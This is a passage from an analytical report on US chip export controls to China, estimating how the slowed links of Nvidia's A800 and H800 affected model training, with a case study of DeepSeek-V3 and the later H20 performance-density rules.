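| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| NVLink, both directions, GB/s | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| NVLink, one direction, GB/s | 300 | 200 | 450 | 200 |
| Licence needed for China, October 2022 | yes | no | yes | no |

The H800's link speed comes from a specification sheet that Reuters saw, according to the Taipei Times. Tencent Cloud advertised computing performance of up to 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H800, the same as the H100's. That figure applies to matrices in which half the entries are zero. The export rule uses the speed for ordinary matrices, which is half as high.

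Nvidia slowed only the scale-up link. The scale-out network depends on separate adapters, and Chinese buyers could still get fast ones. Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster* gives a bandwidth of 3.2 terabits per second between Tencent's H800 servers. That is 400 gigabits per second per chip in a standard eight-chip server, the same as for an H100 with the usual InfiniBand adapter. The slowdown was inside each server, although Wayne Lam of CCS Insight, an analyst whom Lee quotes, called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. Methods that keep their heaviest traffic inside a server, such as tensor parallelism, slowed down the most, while averaging gradients between servers ran as fast as before.

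The H800 also had sharply reduced 64-bit performance. Scientists need 64-bit numbers for simulations in which small rounding errors build up, but developers train language models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the cut hardly affects training. The two-part chip test did not require the cut, but a separate part of the October rule may explain it. The Bureau also restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of 64-bit performance within a set volume.

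The thresholds alone could explain why Nvidia slowed the H100's links instead of cutting its computing performance, so the choice doesn't necessarily show that Nvidia considered links less important. Getting below a TPP of 4,800 would have meant removing about 70 percent of the chip's computing performance, while getting below 600 GB/s meant removing only somewhat more than a third of its link speed. The thresholds explain the choice less well for the A100, since a 4 percent cut in computing performance would have been enough. Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, suggested in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that vendors were probing which of the US restrictions limited them most.

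### What the slower links cost

In an ordinary language model, tensor parallelism places the heaviest load on the scale-up link, so the H800's penalty is most likely to appear there. Suppose *t* chips share every layer and process a batch of *b* tokens. Each chip does *F* operations per second and sends *W* bytes per second in one direction. The model's width, *h*, is the number of values that represent one token between layers.

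A standard layer has about 12*h*² parameters, 4*h*² in the attention part and 8*h*² in the feed-forward part that follows it. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and the chips divide them equally:

arithmetic time = 24*bh*² ÷ (*tF*)

Twice in each layer, after the attention part and after the feed-forward part, the chips must add up their partial results. Each sum covers *b* × *h* numbers of two bytes, or 2*bh* bytes. In the usual method the chips form a ring and pass pieces of the sum to their neighbours. The pieces go round once to collect every chip's contribution and once more to distribute the totals, and on each round a chip sends (*t*−1)/*t* of the data. One sum therefore costs each chip 4*bh*(*t*−1)/*t* bytes, and a layer needs two:

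communication time = 8*bh*(*t*−1) ÷ (*tW*)

Dividing the second time by the first gives

communication ÷ arithmetic = (*t*−1)*F* ÷ (3*hW*)

The batch size cancels out, so larger batches don't help here, although they do in data parallelism. Wider models help because arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only linearly.

Take a server of eight chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a width of 12,288, which is that of GPT-3. At the H100's 450 GB/s in one direction the ratio is 0.42, and at the H800's 200 GB/s it is 0.95. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic and the same traffic. If the forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic time, a whole step looks like this:

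| | Arithmetic | Communication | Step without overlap | Step with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3 | 0.84 | 3.84 | 3 |
| H800 | 3 | 1.90 | 4.90 (27% longer) | 3 (no longer) |
| H100 with half the computing performance | 6 | 0.84 | 6.84 (78% longer) | 6 (100% longer) |

Halving computing performance lengthens a training step far more than the 56 percent cut in link bandwidth. Cutting computing performance by the same 56 percent would make the step 98 percent longer if communication and computation did not overlap.

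Developers can overlap some communication with computation in tensor parallelism by splitting the batch in two and calculating on one half while the sums for the other half are in transit, but the chip processes the smaller pieces less efficiently.

At the H800's ratio of 0.95, perfect overlap only just hides the traffic of the forward pass. With a width of 8,192, as in Llama 3 70B, the ratio rises to 1.42. The same cut in link bandwidth then makes the step 14 percent longer even with perfect overlap, and 37 percent longer with no overlap.

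Developers can compensate by splitting each layer across fewer chips. With four chips instead of eight, the H800's ratio falls to 0.41, slightly better than the ratio for eight H100s. Each chip must then hold twice as much of every layer it works on. To make room, developers can divide the layers among more pipeline stages. This adds idle time, but the loss is smaller than the one caused by the bandwidth shortage.

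The penalty also depends on how fast the chip computes. The next table repeats the calculation for the A800, which computes more slowly than the H800 and had its link bandwidth cut less, and for a hypothetical B300 with the H800's links.

| Change in links, one direction | Ratio in the forward pass | Step without overlap | Step with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to A800: 300 to 200 GB/s | 0.20 to 0.30 | 6% longer | no longer |
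| H100 to H800: 450 to 200 GB/s | 0.42 to 0.95 | 27% longer | no longer |
| B300 with H800 links: 900 to 200 GB/s | 0.47 to 2.14 | 84% longer | 42% longer |

The A800 was barely worse than the A100 on this measure. But a limit fixed in gigabytes per second would have become much more severe with each new generation of chips if it had stayed in force and chipmakers had continued to slow only the links.

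### What the example leaves out

The calculation uses peak speeds for both arithmetic and links. If the chips reach 80 percent of their peak in matrix multiplication while the links run at full speed, the H800's penalty when communication and computation don't overlap falls from 27 to 23 percent. Links don't reach their rated speed either, which pushes the figure back up. Each message takes a fixed time to start, regardless of bandwidth.

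Some of what the formula leaves out would make the penalty smaller. It ignores the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text and needs no extra sums between chips. It also assumes a ring, but switches that add up the partial results themselves can cut the traffic by almost half. Gradient traffic between servers takes the same time on either chip, so any of it that the developer can't overlap with computation makes the percentage difference smaller.

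Other omitted factors would favour the H100. Chips also use the scale-up link for the first stage of averaging gradients and for fetching parameters under fully sharded data parallelism. Communication routines occupy part of the chip, so they slow computation even when the two overlap perfectly. Slow links can also delay training more in a mixture-of-experts model, such as the one that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on H800s, than in a model like GPT-3, because chips must send data to and from the experts.

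### What people in the industry expected

In May 2023, before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in large numbers, the Taipei Times reported estimates collected by Reuters of how much the slower links would slow training. Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped customers train models on limited hardware, expected the whole system to run 10 to 30 percent slower. Rao thought that better algorithms could get around the problem and that it wouldn't become a real barrier for about ten years. In the worked example, the step without overlap takes 13 percent longer if four chips share each layer and 27 percent longer if eight do, which supports Rao's range.

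The same report raised the possibility that some costs could double. An anonymous industry source reasoned that a chip that took twice as long would raise the cost of a training run from $10 million to $20 million, and that Alibaba or Baidu could easily afford this. The source assumed the doubling, which the H800's slower links would rarely cause. Reducing bandwidth from 450 to 200 GB/s makes communication take 2.25 times as long. If communication and arithmetic don't overlap, a training step would take twice as long only if an H100 already spent four times as long on communication as on arithmetic.

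A $10 million training run that takes 27 percent longer costs about $12.7 million at the same hourly rate. A developer who needed to finish sooner could rent more servers, since the network between them was as fast as before. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, reported that AI companies there regarded the handicap as small and manageable.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, replied that the gap would "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. Nvidia had an interest in this claim, since a widening gap supported the argument that the existing rule worked and that its sales to China could continue. Larger training runs don't automatically make slow links more harmful. The ratio of communication to arithmetic falls if developers make the model wider, but rises if they split each layer across more chips or if the chips get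 faster while the links stay the same. The imaginary B300 shows how large the effect of faster chips could have been, so Dally was probably right about future chips, but it is less clear that he was right about larger models on the same H800.

Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, also tied the effect to the size of models but expected the opposite trend. Two years earlier, the industry had assumed models would keep growing, and Daniel thought the restriction would have mattered much more if that were still true. But researchers were by then trying to get similar results from smaller models, which need fewer chips and less traffic between them.

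### What the reported speeds measured

In April 2023 Tencent introduced a cluster of H800 servers and said that training its largest model would take 4 days instead of 11. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* makes clear that the 4 days were a projection and that the 11 days came from Tencent's previous cluster. Tencent's own tests showed a threefold improvement over that older system. The comparison shows that the H800 was a large step forward for a Chinese buyer, but not how much the slower links lengthened training. Measuring that would require running the same model on an H100 cluster. Tencent had also cut the model's training time from 50 days to 11 before it had any H800s, so even large changes in training time need not come from new chips.

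The widely repeated claim that the A800 has 70 percent of the A100's performance has even less evidence to support it. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* repeats the claim from the Chinese site MyDrivers without describing any test. It then takes 30 percent off each of the A100's arithmetic speeds, although Nvidia had not reduced them. Nvidia did reduce the link speed by about that much, from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the 70 percent may be the rounded ratio of those two speeds.

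The highest estimate comes from a remark by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* treats this as the extra computing power needed to train on H800s instead of H100s. The slower links can't explain a factor of four, because they lengthen a training step 2.25-fold at most, and only when the chips spend all their time waiting for NVLink. Even a factor of two would require a run in which arithmetic took up little of the time, so if Liang's figure is accurate, it must include other disadvantages.

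A proper test would run the same model with the same software on H100s and H800s, dividing the work in the best way for each. If both clusters used settings tuned for the H100, the test would exaggerate the slowdown from the H800's slower links, because developers who own H800s would choose smaller tensor-parallel groups.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped the link limit

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. The department also added a second measure, performance density, which covered some chips with a lower TPP.

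The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives three reasons for removing interconnect bandwidth as a criterion: public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) says it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It changed the thresholds so that chips still useful for training advanced AI with military applications would need a licence. "Nearly comparable" fairly describes the H800 in the worked example, where the penalty ranges from nothing to about a quarter.

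In one passage of the rule, the Bureau responds to a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the transfer rate by saying that it is keeping that measure. This looks like a drafting error, because the new thresholds in the same document contain no transfer rate and, according to the press release, the Bureau removed it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that without the link condition, the new limits also covered high-performing gaming chips, which the government didn't want to control as strictly as data-centre chips. Gaming chips can have a high TPP without fast links to other chips, so the old test had excluded them automatically. The Bureau now had to consider whether a maker had designed or marketed a chip for data centres, and it created lighter rules for the fastest gaming chips.

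Officials knew about the problem long before they fixed it. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reports that Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the government had failed to anticipate how quickly Nvidia could develop the H800. *DeepSeek*, Allen's written testimony, draws on conversations with unnamed current and former officials. According to the testimony, they knew that Nvidia could design a chip that stayed below one threshold and exceeded the other, but they assumed that it would take the usual several years. They had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip with about an eighth of the H800's 16-bit speed.

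Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips and can switch off defective parts after manufacture by permanently blowing tiny fuses. According to Allen, the company used the same method to slow the links on finished A100s, so it didn't need a new design. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022, before Nvidia announced the H800, the government understood internally that the policy would not have its intended effect. The government took another ten months to change the rule. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, but that total covers all its products, and no precise figures for the two chips are available.

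The failure of the 2022 rule doesn't prove that limits on links can't work, because the rule left the H800 with 400 GB/s. By the same formula, cutting the links to a combined 200 GB/s in both directions would make the step 77 percent longer without overlap, about as much as halving the computing performance. But developers could reduce that increase to 20 percent by splitting each layer across four chips instead of eight, not counting any extra time needed to fit the model into memory. They have no similar remedy for slow arithmetic on a fixed number of chips unless they find a training method that needs fewer operations.

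## DeepSeek-V3: a leading model trained on chips with slower links

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the company's models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. DeepSeek also published details of the training run, including the timing of a single step, so outsiders can estimate how much training time it lost by working around the slower links.

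### The training run

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the main figures. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on that many chips, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

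At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by CSIS, considers the final run a very unhelpful basis for estimating a model's real cost.

Much of the saving came from the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the hardware, reports that V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. A developer with H100s could have made the same saving. It was harder to exploit on H800s, which have slower links, because dividing the model into experts reduces the arithmetic but adds traffic between chips.

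### How DeepSeek reduced and hid the traffic

Most layers of V3 contain one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which the model picks eight for each token. DeepSeek divided the 256 among the 64 chips of eight servers. It calls sending tokens to their experts "dispatch" and returning the results "combine". According to DeepSeek's technical report, the ratio of computation to communication was about 1:1, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if the two had not overlapped.

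An H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in one direction, of which about 160 GB/s is usable, while InfiniBand nominally carries 50 GB/s. DeepSeek therefore sent each token over InfiniBand at most once to any server, then used NVLink to pass it to the chips there that needed it. It also restricted the model's choice of experts so that each token's eight experts sat in at most four servers.

The cap halves InfiniBand traffic in the worst case, when the eight experts are in eight different servers. The average saving is about a quarter, because eight experts picked at random would be spread across 5.3 servers on average and the cap limits them to four. However, the cap sometimes excludes an expert the model would otherwise have used, and the programmers have to coordinate two networks of different speeds.

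DeepSeek divided V3's layers among pipeline stages and wrote its own schedule, DualPipe, to run them. DualPipe splits the work on each small batch into attention, dispatch, expert arithmetic and combine, then pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another on the same chip. While the chip calculates for one batch, it sends or receives data for the other, and then the batches swap roles.

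DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends at once, which shortens the idle time at the start and end of a step. Each chip must hold two sets of parameters for this, though the second takes up little memory because the experts are spread over so many chips. Zhao and colleagues timed a full training step on 2,048 chips:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes running together | 13.95 | 70% |
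| Forward pass alone | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward pass alone | 2.47 | 12% |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 2.06 | 10% |
| Optimiser | 0.29 | 1% |

An H800 contains 132 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that normally do arithmetic. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them to communication, which reduced the chip's capacity for arithmetic by as much as 15 percent. These processors forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copied it between buffers, added up the experts' results and converted numbers between formats. The engineers had to write the communication routines by hand.

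DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient on the H800's slower NVLink. V3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide and have about as many active parameters as an ordinary layer of that width. By the formula from the previous section, if eight H800s shared each layer, communication in the forward pass would take 1.6 times as long as arithmetic, compared with 0.7 times on H100s. DeepSeek fit the unsplit layers into memory by using pipeline stages and recalculating some activations.

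DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which the H800 multiplies twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also sent tokens out in 8 bits but got the results back in 16 bits to protect accuracy, so a round trip took three bytes per number instead of four.

Using 8-bit numbers made the software harder to write. The H800's Tensor Cores keep too few digits when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek had to give each small block of numbers its own scale. Both problems required the software to move partial results from the Tensor Cores to slower parts of the chip for correction. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25 percent.

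DeepSeek also tried to compress the traffic further with a logarithmic number format. The format preserved accuracy well, but the computation needed to encode and decode the data would have added 50 to 100 percent overhead, so the engineers dropped it.

### How much of the chips' speed DeepSeek used

The usual rule gives a first estimate of utilisation:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

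3.3 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip

That is about 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues report 39 to 44 percent for the same model, but they also count the arithmetic attention uses to compare tokens, which the rule of six omits. Their lower figure includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, the only ones the model uses, and their higher figure includes all comparisons.

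| Operations counted per token | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (rule of six) | 342 | 35% | 17% |
| 250 billion (with the comparisons the model uses) | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| 280 billion (with all comparisons) | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so the same work is half as large a share of it. Neither peak is an exact basis for measuring utilisation, because DeepSeek kept attention and some sensitive parts of the model in higher-precision formats. If all the work on parameters ran at the 8-bit peak and the attention comparisons ran at the 16-bit peak, a chip would need 0.14 milliseconds per token. V3's chips took 0.65 milliseconds, so they ran at about 22 percent of the speed the hardware could have reached with that mix.

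These figures probably describe steady running, without time lost to failures. DeepSeek's technical report gives a speed of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 chip-hours, so the company seems to have calculated the total from a typical speed. The published step timings imply the same speed to within 0.1 percent.

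### Whether software absorbed the slower links

The run can be read as evidence that the 2022 link limit failed because good software made up for the slower links. V3 matched leading models, and its chips did about as much useful arithmetic, relative to their 16-bit peak, as Meta's full-speed H100s. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, since Meta reached its 38 to 43 percent without 8-bit arithmetic. But mixture-of-experts models like V3 are harder to run efficiently, and Reflection's Beam reached only 18 percent on much faster links.

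Buyers' behaviour also suggests that Chinese developers did not find the slower links a serious handicap. CSIS cites press reports that there was practically no demand for large-scale chip smuggling into China while the A800 and H800 were on sale. Otherwise, some developers would presumably have paid smugglers for H100s. The workarounds took a great deal of engineering, but a company has to develop them only once. DeepSeek released its routines for expert traffic and 8-bit multiplication as free software, so other owners of H800s could use them too.

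Part of the explanation, though, is that DeepSeek moved the heaviest traffic to a network that the rule had not slowed. In the forward pass, a token whose experts sit in four other servers generates about 86 kilobytes of traffic per expert layer, sent and received, which takes 1.7 microseconds over InfiniBand. The layer's arithmetic takes 1.4 microseconds at the 16-bit peak and longer in practice, which fits DeepSeek's computation-to-communication ratio of roughly 1:1.

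NVLink had spare capacity. At 160 GB/s, it can pass each arriving token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver it, while a V3 token sent to four servers needs an average of only two experts on each. H100s would not have moved tokens between experts any faster with this design, because their servers normally have the same InfiniBand adapters. V3 is therefore good evidence that developers can easily work around a limit on scale-up links alone, but much weaker evidence about a limit that also covers the network.

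### What the slower links still cost

On the other reading, the slower links reduced the arithmetic DeepSeek's chips could do and limited its choices. A rough estimate from the published figures is that the same training would have taken up to 24 percent less time if faster links had freed all 20 communication processors for arithmetic and removed the pipeline's idle time.

H100s wouldn't have recovered all of that, since their owners also use some of each chip for communication and often use pipelines. But the estimate may also be too low, because the timings don't show whether chips ever waited for data while the two passes ran together. It also excludes any harm to the model from restricting its choice of experts. Still, it is close to the 10 to 30 percent that Naveen Rao of MosaicML expected from the H800's links before DeepSeek trained V3.

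The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. That argument is about chips in general, whereas any delay to V3 from the chip itself had to come mainly from its slower links. If those links made training take 31 percent longer, they accounted for less than two weeks of the 54-day run.

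In a larger run, the chips could be idle for a much larger share of each step. Each step of V3's training covered about 63 million tokens, or 30,700 per chip. With eight times as many chips and the same batch, each chip would have an eighth of the work, which would take about 2.2 seconds per step. The pipeline's 2.06 seconds of idle time would not shrink, so the chips would be idle for almost half the step.

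DeepSeek's engineers would try to avoid such a loss by rearranging the work. They could enlarge the batch, or shorten the pipeline by splitting layers across the chips in a server. But splitting layers this way is tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had ruled out because of the slower NVLink. A run on 2,048 chips also doesn't show whether DeepSeek's methods would work as well on the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

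DeepSeek had planned a larger network than it built. Zhao and colleagues describe a design with eight parallel planes, in which each server has one adapter on each plane, that could connect up to 16,384 chips through only two layers of switches. They estimate that it costs about $4,400 per chip connected, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. In tests with 2,048 chips, V3 trained equally fast on this network and on a standard one. DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 chips, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

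### What DeepSeek asked chipmakers to change

DeepSeek asked for better communication hardware in both papers, mainly a dedicated processor to do the work that occupied the 20 streaming multiprocessors. Zhao and colleagues also want chipmakers to merge the scale-up link and the scale-out network into one system, so that a chip can send a token to any other chip without software forwarding it between the two.

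To reduce delays and congestion, Zhao and colleagues also ask for network adapters inside the chip package, hardware that gives urgent traffic priority, and Ethernet switches with lower latency. They propose circuits that compress data as it enters the network, which would make their logarithmic format practical.

These requests support the view that communication was a problem for DeepSeek, but few are simply for more bandwidth. Most are for changes that would reduce the computing capacity a chip uses for communication or the time a message takes to arrive. The H100 has the same streaming multiprocessors and the same separation between NVLink and InfiniBand as the H800, so many of DeepSeek's complaints were unrelated to the export rule.

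### Which chips DeepSeek used

All of this assumes that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. If it used H100s, the run is not evidence about training with slower NVLink. DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide its use of H100s, because admitting it would have amounted to a confession under US law, according to CSIS.

The software's design is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account. Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery pointed out that many of V3's features make sense for chips with limited interconnect bandwidth. CSIS finds this persuasive for V3, but notes that it doesn't prove the company owned only H800s. The utilisation figures don't show which chip was used, because the H800 and H100 have the same peak speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Limiting the number of servers each token is sent to would also help on H100s, where InfiniBand is just as slow. Giving up tensor parallelism is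 stronger evidence, although the developer of a mixture-of-experts model might do that on H100s as well.

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s (a later chip for the Chinese market) and 10,000 A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on H100s. Both claims could be true even if V3 was trained on H800s, because the first concerns total chip stock and the second concerns a later model. IFP thinks the V3 cluster probably broke the US ban on supplying chips for large Chinese supercomputers, whichever chips were in it.

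DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was complaining about the supply of chips, which a limit on computing performance directly restricts.

### What DeepSeek's later models add

Slow links also became a problem during reinforcement learning, when reasoning models such as R1 generate large amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 can generate at most 67 tokens per second for one user when its experts are spread over a 50 GB/s network, and about 1,200 on a 72-chip rack whose links run at 900 GB/s. Both figures are theoretical and assume that communication is the bottleneck. They also compare a network with a rack-scale link, so H100 servers on the same InfiniBand would face the lower limit too.

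*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, its training took about three times as much compute as V3's. DeepSeek removed the cap on how many servers each token could be sent to, and redesigned the division of work to keep training efficient. It also halved the traffic for averaging the experts' gradients by sending them as 16-bit numbers.

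V4's software divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chip calculates for one wave, it receives tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. In DeepSeek's measurements, communication in an expert layer took less time than computation, so the company concluded that the system could tolerate slower links without losing speed. It tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over software without this overlap. Those tests used finished models, so the gain in training may differ.

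DeepSeek also worked out how much bandwidth is enough. An expert consists of three matrices, each *h* by *d*, where *h* is the width of the model and *d* the width of the expert. One token therefore needs 6*hd* operations in an expert. It sends *h* one-byte numbers there and gets *h* two-byte numbers back, or 3*h* bytes in all. Communication can hide completely behind arithmetic if

computing performance ÷ bandwidth ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*

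The larger version of V4 has experts 3,072 wide, so the threshold is 6,144 operations per byte, and each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can keep up with 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. Applied to the older Nvidia chips, the rule gives:

| Link, one direction | Arithmetic it can keep up with | 8-bit peak of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, 50 GB/s | 307 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| H800 NVLink, 200 GB/s | 1,229 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
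| H100 NVLink, 450 GB/s | 2,765 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |

By this measure, the H100's NVLink is faster than V4 needs, and the H800's is too slow for the chip's full 8-bit speed. In practice the H800's link would often be fast enough, because chips rarely come near their peak speed and can send data while they calculate attention. V4's smaller version needs one and a half times as much bandwidth for the same arithmetic, because its experts are only 2,048 wide.

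Above the threshold, DeepSeek sees diminishing returns from further bandwidth, and it now advises chipmakers to aim for a balance instead of raising link speed without limit. With full overlap, a chip calculates, reads memory and communicates at the same time, which can push it to its power limit and slow it down. DeepSeek therefore also asks for more headroom in the power supply.

DeepSeek now wants to train on Chinese chips. Liang told investors that this was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that the company is also helping Huawei design future chips. Huawei chips have already been used to refine a DeepSeek model, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling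 with training in June, according to Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026). The next model, V5, would be a harder test, because DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

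## The H20 and H200: which limits replaced the one on links

When the Commerce Department dropped the link limit in October 2023, it kept the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon die. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about a seventh of the H100's computing performance but the same link speed and more memory bandwidth. The earlier H800 had the H100's computing performance but slower links, so comparing it with the H20 shows whether a buyer loses more from slow links or from slow computation.

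### How performance density works

If the rule had limited only TPP, buyers could have combined smaller chips that each stayed below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for adding performance density. The H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of 814 square millimetres, or 19.4 per square millimetre. If Nvidia cut the design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,950, under the limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence.

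The October 2023 rule set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, which officials normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, which officials normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to the Bureau |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to the Bureau |

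Officials have 25 days to object to a notice. The Bureau considered the chips in the lower two rows less powerful, but still good enough to train large models if the buyer had enough resources. Chips outside all four rows needed neither a licence nor a notice under these thresholds.

The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 148 trillion in 16-bit, which give the same TPP. Nvidia based it on the H100's die, so the calculation is:

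TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2, so it falls outside every row. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, it would have needed advance notice. The density limit therefore favours large dies, and Nvidia met it by using only part of a large die's capacity.

Two weeks after the rule was published, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. Mass production was to begin within a month.

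The density limit also does not cover very small chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten, each piece would have a TPP of 1,580, below the lowest threshold. But a buyer would have to connect ten of them, each with its own memory and links, to replace one H100. The rule did not limit the speed of those links, so it relied on the cost and difficulty of joining so many chips to deter buyers.

### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

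The table compares the H20 with the H100, the H800 and the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing performance, TFLOP/s | 990 | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| NVLink, both directions, GB/s | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
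| Operations per byte sent over NVLink | 2,200 | 4,950 | 330 | 2,200 |

The last row shows 16-bit computing performance divided by one-way NVLink bandwidth. An H800 must do 15 times as many operations per byte sent as an H20 to avoid sitting idle while data moves over its links.

### Training on the H20

The eight-chip example used to compare the H100 with the H800 also works for the H20, with the same model and unit of time.

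| | Arithmetic | Communication | Step without overlap | Step with perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3 | 0.84 | 3.84 | 3 |
| H800 | 3 | 1.90 | 4.90 | 3 |
| H20 | 20.1 | 0.84 | 20.9 | 20.1 |

Training takes 4.3 to 6.7 times as long on H20s as on the same number of H800s. The H20's fast links barely help here, because communication takes only 4 percent as long as arithmetic. These figures are based on peak speeds, and an H20 would probably get closer to its peak than an H800 because it waits less for data.

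Fast links do help a buyer who makes up for the H20's slower arithmetic by adding chips. With the usual 50 GB/s network adapter, an H800 must process about 19,800 tokens per step for its arithmetic to take at least as long as averaging the gradients, while an H20 needs about 3,000. A batch large enough to keep 1,000 H800s busy can therefore keep 6,700 H20s busy, which would finish it in about the same time. IFP puts the average price of an H20 at roughly $12,000, so matching one H800 costs up to $80,000, plus the extra servers, network equipment and electricity. The H20's handicap is mainly the cost and limited supply of the extra chips.

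IFP's estimate for an actual model supports the same conclusion. Tencent reportedly used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train Hunyuan-Large, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s would have needed four months at 90 percent utilisation or nine months at 40 percent, and considers the longer time more realistic. At 40 percent utilisation, the H20s would use about six times as many chip-days as DeepSeek's H800s did for V3, although part of DeepSeek's advantage came from 8-bit arithmetic.

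### Running a trained model

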